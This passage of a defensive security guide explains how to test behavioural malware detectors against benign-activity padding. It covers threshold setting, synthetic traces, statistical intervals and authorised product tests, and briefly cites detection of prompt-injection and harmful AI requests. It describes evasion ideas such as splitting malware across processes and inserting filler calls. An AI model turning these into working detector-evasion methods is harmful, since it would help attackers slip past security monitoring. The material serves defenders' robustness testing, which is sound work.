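A behavioural detector has an advantage here, because the hidden program has to run eventually. But malware might use different calls, as in Wagner and Soto's rewritten attack, or divide its work between several processes so that each does little that looks suspicious. Dividing the work can evade even a monotonic score, because each process's trace contains fewer harmful actions.

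### Evidence beyond a single score

Some disguises are harder when a detector can see the arguments of API calls. Microsoft gives the example of a program that adds an entry to the part of the Windows registry that lists what to start automatically. The argument is evidence that the program is meant to keep running after a restart, and making many harmless registry changes elsewhere doesn't remove that evidence.

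Process ancestry helps when malware splits its work across processes. Microsoft's *Client behavioral blocking* describes a system in which cloud models receive suspicious behaviours along with their process tree. If one process downloads a file, a second changes the registry and a third deletes backups, the models can consider all three actions together. Microsoft has also described neural networks that analyse signals from such trees in chronological order. Like other sequence models, these networks might be sensitive to inserted events, but an attacker would have to produce events that count as signals. Repeated reads of a harmless file probably would not count.

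Rules for high-risk actions don't need an overall score. Microsoft reports that the behaviour engine in its antivirus software monitors more than 500 attack techniques and uses them as triggers for further analysis. A trigger that responds to one event is monotonic, like the Falco rules that caught the rewritten scripts. Triggering analysis instead of immediately blocking the program also avoids stopping ordinary installers, which add programs to the automatic start list as malware does.

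A defender can make a rule more precise by requiring several actions by the same process tree, such as changing the automatic start list and deleting backups. Such a rule is still monotonic, but an attacker can avoid it by leaving out any one of them. Exceptions are riskier. If a rule ignores programs that also behave like backup software, an attacker can switch it off by adding that behaviour, much as adding game strings exploited Cylance's special treatment of one kind of file. An exception is safer if it relies on something hard to add. Incer and colleagues, for example, trusted only signatures from well-known publishers that had signed at least 100 benign programs in their data and no malicious ones.

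## How defenders can test thresholds with synthetic benign sequences

Before replacing a detector, a defender can measure how well it withstands added benign activity. Recorded traces are enough for most of this testing. The defender copies a malicious trace, inserts harmless activity into the copy and scores both versions, without altering or running any malware. This feature-space test covers only the detection model, but it is safe and takes so little compute that the defender can repeat it after every update.

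### Setting the threshold before the test

The defender sets the threshold on real benign traces and keeps it fixed throughout the test. Lowering it for the padded traces could hide a drop in detection by allowing more false alarms.

Suppose a defender wants a 1% false-positive rate and has 10,000 benign traces for setting the threshold. They set it at the score that 100 of these traces exceed. If the traces are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true false-positive rate is about 0.8% to 1.2%.

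The test needs three separate sets of benign traces, none of them from the training data:

- traces for setting the threshold
- traces from a later period, for measuring the false-positive rate
- traces that supply harmless activity to insert

All traces of one program should be in the same data split. If the inserted activity came from the training data, the detector might have memorised it as benign, and the test would make the detector seem weaker than it is.

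*ML-Powered LDAP Reconnaissance Detection using Weak Supervision* (Drew, Zinar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the security company CrowdStrike set thresholds for a detector of suspicious searches in company directories. The team started from the number of false alarms a customer would tolerate, fewer than one a day on average. They also kept all of a user's searches in the same part of the data, so that the model couldn't do well just by recognising users. However, they chose the thresholds on the same test data they used to report the results. With so much data, this probably made the results look only slightly better, but it left no unused data to check whether the false-alarm limit would hold.

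In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a large company's network activity ten times, set thresholds on three of the simulations and measured detection on the other seven.

Testing on later data matters because a threshold can go out of date. Canale also trained a static detector on three months of files, set its threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.1% and tested it on each of the following months. The actual rate reached 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in the next. At a million benign files a day, 0.62% would mean 6,200 false alarms instead of 1,000. The area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on the threshold, stayed above 0.998 throughout.

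### Choosing what to add

For each malicious trace, the defender makes copies with 20%, 50% and 100% more calls, keeping the original calls in order. The defender adds the benign calls before the detector's software shortens the trace or converts it into numbers. Otherwise, the test would miss cases where the added calls push harmful ones past the cut-off. Position also matters, so for each percentage the defender tries adding the calls at the start, in one block in the middle, and spread through the trace.

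The additions come from three sources, which help to separate different causes of failure:

- **Random calls**, drawn from the types the product records, make the trace longer and break up patterns without imitating any real task.
- **Replayed segments** are unbroken stretches of real benign traces, with their arguments. They contain the evidence that the detector has learned to associate with ordinary software.
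- **Model-generated segments** are harmless tasks that a language model writes out as events in the product's telemetry format. They can include combinations that are missing from the recordings.

If random calls lower the scores as much as replayed segments do, the detector is probably sensitive to length or position. If replayed segments lower the scores much more than random calls do, benign evidence is probably cancelling malicious evidence. If only the generated segments lower the scores much, they may contain something unrealistic that happens to have that effect.

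None of these additions exploits knowledge of the detector, so the test measures resistance to unguided filler. A good result is weak evidence that the detector would resist an attacker who can test against it, because guided insertion hid far more malware than random insertion in Digregorio and colleagues' experiment.

The defender should also add the same segments to benign traces. If those traces then score higher, the detector may have learned to treat the segments as a sign of malware.

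### Scoring the synthetic traces alone

Defenders also need to test the synthetic benign activity without any malware. If the detector flags 1% of real benign traces but 10% of synthetic ones, either the synthetic traces are unrealistic or the detector tends to wrongly flag the tasks they represent. Synthetic traces that score far lower than real benign ones are also suspicious, because they would hide malware better than real activity could.

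A benign-only test can show that two detectors with the same detection rate differ in how often they raise false alarms. Gelman, Hastings and Kenley (2025), in *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection*, asked two language models to find insider threats, meaning harmful acts by an organisation's own staff, in synthetic system logs. Both models caught all four threats in a set of 385 entries. In a separate set of 385 entries that contained no threats, Claude Sonnet 3.7 flagged 12% and GPT-4o flagged 46%.

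Four threats are also too few to establish a detection rate. Even if a model detected all four, the 95% confidence interval would start at 40%, and running each model three times on the same four entries doesn't add independent evidence. Accuracy would be misleading because 99% of the entries were harmless. The comparison may favour Claude because, according to the paper, the same model generated the logs.

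In *OrgForge-IT*, Flynt (2026) tested ten language models on 51 simulated days of office activity. A conventional program generated the events and kept the correct labels, while language models wrote only the text of messages and documents. This prevents records of the same event from contradicting each other, a common fault in generated logs. Two of the models had the same F1 of 0.80 for their final verdicts, but before any threat began, one had wrongly flagged 1 of 48 innocent employees and the other had flagged 39. The difference is too large to be chance, although 48 employees are too few to measure a low rate precisely. The 95% interval for the better model's false-positive rate runs from almost zero to 11%.

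### Comparing each trace with its original

The defender compares each padded trace with its own unmodified version, because some malware is much easier to detect than others. Canale's simulator supports this comparison by keeping every original event when the experimenter adds something.

The invented example below uses one trace from each of 200 malicious programs. The additions amount to 50% of each trace, and the threshold is the same before and after they are made.

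| | Flagged with additions | Missed with additions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged without additions | 124 | 36 | 160 |
| Missed without additions | 6 | 34 | 40 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

The true-positive rate falls from 80% to 65%. The additions hide 36 programs but reveal 6 others, perhaps because the filler looks suspicious in those traces. If b programs go from flagged to missed, c go the other way and n is the total, the fall in detection is (b − c)/n. Its standard error is approximately

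√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

The fall is 15 percentage points and the standard error is about 3, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 9 to 21 points. If the defender had tested two unrelated groups of 200 programs and found the same rates, the interval would be wider, from about 6 to 24 points. The true-positive rates also need intervals; for 160 out of 200, the exact interval is about 74% to 85%.

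These calculations assume one result per program. If defenders make ten random versions of each padded trace, they should average the results for each program instead of treating the versions as 2,000 independent observations. For programs with several recorded traces, they can repeatedly draw one trace per program, as Kaya and colleagues did.

The change in each trace's score can reveal a weakness before any verdict changes, but simple subtraction can mislead near the ends of the scale. If scores are probabilities, it helps to convert each score s into odds, s/(1 − s). A fall from 0.999 to 0.990 cuts the odds of malware from 999 to 99, while a larger fall from 0.55 to 0.45 cuts them by only a third. With a threshold of 0.50, only the second trace escapes detection, so the defender should report both the change in odds and the change in verdict.

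An average detection rate can also hide a malware family that the detector often misses. In one of Kaya and colleagues' sandbox tests, the model caught 95.6% of malware from known families but only 38.4% of the rest. Defenders should therefore report results separately for each family and for malware with no known family. Results for small families are imprecise. If the detector catches 5 of 10 programs, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 19% to 81%.

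### Checking whether synthetic activity is realistic

A generated segment can look plausible to a person and still be impossible, for example if a process acts before it starts. The defender can check for such errors automatically, and can check the calls' arguments the same way. File paths should exist on the kind of computer the trace represents, handles should match the calls that created them, and timestamps should increase. The added calls also must not interfere with the original trace, for instance by closing a file that the malware uses later.

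In *State Machine Guided Multi-Relational Synthetic Data from Logs for Anomaly Detection*, Khanal and Narayan (2026) used language models to work out from real software logs which events can follow which. This produced a state machine, a map of a program's possible states and the steps between them. When the models used this map to generate new logs, 98.5% of the steps were valid, compared with 71.4% without it. A defender could build a similar map from benign API traces.

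Even at 98.5% validity, a synthetic trace with 100 steps would contain 1.5 invalid steps on average, and a detector might react to them. The check is also partly circular, since the same state machine guided the generation and judged the result. Khanal and Narayan therefore also compared the synthetic logs with real ones.

One way to compare real and synthetic traces is to measure how often short runs of events occur in each set. Khanal and Narayan used a distance that is 0 when the frequencies are identical. It was 0.091 with the state machine and 0.206 without it. The distance doesn't have to be 0, because real computers also differ from each other. To interpret this distance, a defender should also measure the distance between two sets of real traces that the generator never used.

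Synthetic data can match real data closely on average but still lack its irregularities. *Knowledge-to-Data* (2026) used language models to generate network traffic that closely matched real traffic, with similarity scores of up to 0.979 out of 1. But it also reports that the models reproduced random signal noise less well. API traces have their own irregularities, such as failed calls, retries and interruptions from other programs. A generator that leaves these out may produce benign activity that is more regular than real activity.

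Defenders can also train a classifier to tell real traces from synthetic ones and test it on traces it hasn't seen. An area under the curve of 0.5 means it does no better than guessing. Khanal and Narayan's classifier scored 0.503 on logs generated with the state machine and 0.621 on those generated without it. A score near 0.5 is reassuring only if the classifier is capable, because a weak one may miss differences that the malware detector would pick up. Defenders can check the classifier's ability by giving it some deliberately flawed traces.

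If the classifier succeeds, the defender needs to know which differences it used. In *PHASE*, Lamp, Hiser and colleagues (2025) trained a model that distinguishes human from automated network activity with over 90% accuracy. They used it to examine a popular tool for simulating office workers, identified the patterns that made the tool's activity look artificial, and changed its settings to make the activity more realistic. A defender who improves a generator this way should check the result with a new classifier, because the changes may only have removed the differences that the old one used.

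Canale checked the simulated network for unwanted clues by training simple classifiers to separate attack events from normal ones, each using only one kind of information. The area under the curve was 0.50 for identifiers such as session numbers, 0.61 for the pattern of filled-in fields, 0.63 for timing and 0.72 for the content of the events. Canale concludes that little information leaked through the fields and timing. That seems fair, but with a score of 0.63, a detector can still gain something from timing alone. A defender could run the same check on synthetic decoys, testing call names, arguments and times separately.

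The simulated people in Canale's network were also much more alike than real users. This can make false-positive rates look too low, since unusual but innocent behaviour causes many false alarms. Synthetic benign traces can therefore supplement real traces in a false-positive test but shouldn't replace them.

### When a detector learns the generator's habits

A defender who retrains the detector on malware padded with generated segments may find that it then catches nearly all such malware. The detector may have learned to recognise harmful activity despite the filler, or it may have learned patterns specific to the generator, such as a frequently repeated order of tasks or unusually regular timing. If it relies on the generator's patterns, it would fail against filler from another source and might flag legitimate programs that share those patterns.

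*Synthetic Artifact Auditing* (2025) proposes a related effect in text classifiers. Those trained on more LLM-generated text should be more confident about synthetic inputs and less confident about real ones, because LLM-generated text differs from human text in vocabulary and structure. The same could happen to detectors retrained on generated traces, which a defender can check by comparing a retrained detector's confidence on real and generated traces of the same tasks.

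To reduce the risk, defenders can add generated segments to both malicious and benign training traces, so that their presence doesn't reveal the label. They can also train with segments from one generator and test with replayed activity and segments from another. In Canale's simulation, tuned rules caught 85% of the attack types their author had seen during tuning but only 22% of new types. The new types may have been harder to detect, but such a large drop shows how much a test on familiar examples can overstate detection.

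For *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule*, Maiorano (2026) built software that turns the results of simulated attacks into detection rules for a SIEM, a system that collects an organisation's logs and searches them for signs of attack. The software tested each rule on a log entry created from the rule's own first keyword, so the test couldn't fail in any informative way. All 15 rules tested this way fired. Maiorano calls this true-positive test "self-referential" and uses it only to confirm that the test software works.

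By contrast, the original rules for this kind of attack detected none of 50 harmful requests to AI systems from a public collection called AdvBench. After Maiorano broadened the rules, they detected 31 in a prototype and 30 in the finished software. The same rules detected only 15 in a real SIEM, which handled some search patterns differently and was stricter about capital letters.

By then AdvBench was no longer a fully independent test, because its results had prompted the changes to the rules. The rules fired on 7 of 50 requests from a second collection, HarmBench. HarmBench covers more kinds of harm, which may explain part of the drop. A defender who changes a detector after a failed decoy test likewise needs new malware and new filler for the next test.

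### What the false-positive rate means in practice

Suppose a product scores one million benign traces and 100 padded malicious traces a day. The detector catches 60 of the malicious programs, down from 80 before they were padded. Lowering the threshold would bring detection back to 80 but raise the false-positive rate from 1% to 3%.

| Threshold | Malicious traces caught | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are correct |
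|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 10,000 | 0.6% |
| Lowered | 80 | 30,000 | 0.3% |

Lowering the threshold recovers 20 detections but adds 20,000 false alarms, or 1,000 per recovered detection. At five minutes per alarm, analysts would spend over 800 hours a day checking false alarms at the original threshold and 2,500 hours at the lower one. If they can handle only 100 false alarms a day, the false-positive rate can be no higher than 0.01%.

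Many tests hide this problem because they contain a far higher proportion of attacks than real traffic does. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) examined detectors of prompt injection, text that tries to make an AI system follow an attacker's instructions. When one input in ten was an attack, 89% of one detector's alarms were correct. At the same threshold, only 7% would be correct if one input in a thousand were an attack. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a guide to designing security studies, lists ten common pitfalls, including this mistake, known as base-rate neglect, and testing only in a laboratory.

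A small benign test can't confirm a low false-positive rate. Suppose a detector raises no alarms on 300 independent benign traces. If its true false-positive rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%.

The defender can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the false-alarm rate is below about 1%. At a million traces a day, that could still mean almost 10,000 false alarms. To lower the limit to 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 independent traces without an alarm, and for 0.01%, about 30,000.

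Related traces provide less evidence than independent ones. If the 300 traces came from 30 programs, and all ten traces of each program always received the same verdict, the defender would have only 30 independent observations, and the upper limit would be 9.5%. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) warns of this problem in network data, where many records can come from the same computer or session. It recommends an independent benign sample for anyone who wants to claim a low false-positive rate.

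Zero alarms can also mean that the detector isn't working. In Maiorano's SIEM, the rules for web attacks raised no alarms on 50 benign requests because a conversion problem prevented them from firing. A benign test should therefore include a few known malicious traces that a working detector is certain to flag.

### Choosing a response to a failed test

The defender first runs the detector on unmodified malware traces. If it misses half of them, as the best models did on real computers in Kaya and colleagues' study, vulnerability to decoys isn't its main problem. If it does well on them but does badly once benign sequences are added, the pattern of failures helps the defender choose a remedy.

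**Lowering the threshold** makes sense when the padded malware scores just below it and few benign traces score between the two. In the invented example, 2% of benign traces fall in that range, so lowering the threshold would cause too many false alarms. If only 0.01% did, the defender would recover 20 detections for 100 extra false alarms, which many organisations would accept. Defenders should confirm the new false-alarm rate on benign traces that they didn't use to choose the threshold. A lower threshold may also be acceptable if crossing it only sends a trace to another automatic check, without alerting a person or blocking the program.

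Changing the scoring rule is a better choice than retraining when adding more random calls steadily lowers scores, whatever the malware family. This pattern suggests that the detector averages over the whole trace or cuts it off too early, and retraining would fix neither problem. The defender could score shorter windows, keep more of the trace or add a monotonic classifier. Each of these changes the distribution of scores, so the defender has to reset the threshold and repeat the benign test before comparing detection rates.

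Retraining is more promising when the failures involve particular kinds of benign activity, or when detection has also fallen on recent unmodified traces. The proportion of each class in the new training data matters, because adding synthetic data can make a detector worse even when that data is good enough to use alone. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.97 for a model trained on real network traffic and 0.96 for one trained on synthetic traffic, but 0.87 when the two were mixed without controlling the share of each class.

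Additional real traces may help too. When Kaya and colleagues trained a model with one trace per program from users' computers, it caught 43.0% of the malware. Using four traces per program, recorded on different computers, raised this to 49.5%, and using sixteen raised it to 49.9%. A defender with limited storage could therefore collect four traces from many programs instead of sixteen from a few.

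**Adding another detector** is the remaining option when the traces don't contain enough evidence to separate the malware from ordinary software. Canale found that none of the usable detectors in the simulated network could recognise certain large-scale data theft. An extra detector that compared the volume of data with what was normal at that hour found 29 of 39 such cases, and the complete system's false alarms fell from 18.6 to 17.4 a day. A simpler version that ignored the time of day found 24 and also raised false alarms about nightly backups. The results are encouraging, but Canale designed the detector after seeing which attacks the system had missed, and tested it only in the simulation.

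A second detector usually adds false alarms. If two detectors each flag 1% of benign traces and either can raise an alarm, the combined false-positive rate is between 1% and 2%, depending on how often they flag the same traces. To guarantee a combined rate of at most 1%, the defender could set each detector to 0.5%, though this may make them miss more attacks. The defender should compare the pair with the original detector at the same total false-positive rate.

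### Checking the whole product

A detector that passes all these tests may still fail in use. A real program behaves differently from run to run, and its extra activity can change its timing, delay the harmful actions or fill the sensor's buffers so that later events are lost. However, other parts of the product may catch malware that the behavioural model misses.

Defenders can check these effects by testing the complete product. The organisation that owns the computers has to authorise the test in writing, and the defender should confirm that the vendor's terms allow it. The test should run on disposable machines in an isolated network, with the product version and settings that the organisation normally uses. Many products rely on cloud models, so complete isolation could switch off part of the protection. Allowing a controlled connection only to the vendor's service avoids this.

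Defenders can run this test without live malware by using an approved attack-simulation tool to carry out reversible actions on dummy files and accounts, such as copying a folder of invented records to a test server. They run each scenario with and without separate harmless activity, in random order and on several machines. The harmless activity should be ordinary work that the organisation's own programs perform. Defenders shouldn't keep adjusting it until the product misses the simulated attack, because they would then be developing an evasion method instead of testing the defence.

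The machines also need realistic background activity. *ACTING* (2026) describes a cyber range, an isolated network for security exercises, with simulated users who follow a timetable. Some behave like ordinary employees, some act as attackers, and others perform neutral tasks such as creating files or browsing the web. The platform is for training people, but a product test could use the same setup. Lamp and colleagues' findings suggest that testers should first check the simulated users for artificial patterns.

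For each run, the defender records which harmful and added actions the sensor logged, the behavioural model's score if the product shows it, and whether the product raised an alarm or stopped the activity. If the sensor logged none of the added actions, an unchanged verdict is no evidence that the model is robust to them. If it logged the added actions but failed to log some of the harmful ones, the problem is in data collection, and changing the threshold won't fix it.

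The exercise also produces telemetry that looks like an attack surrounded by benign work. The defender should ask the vendor to keep these records out of its training data, or at least label them as a test, so they don't distort the next model.
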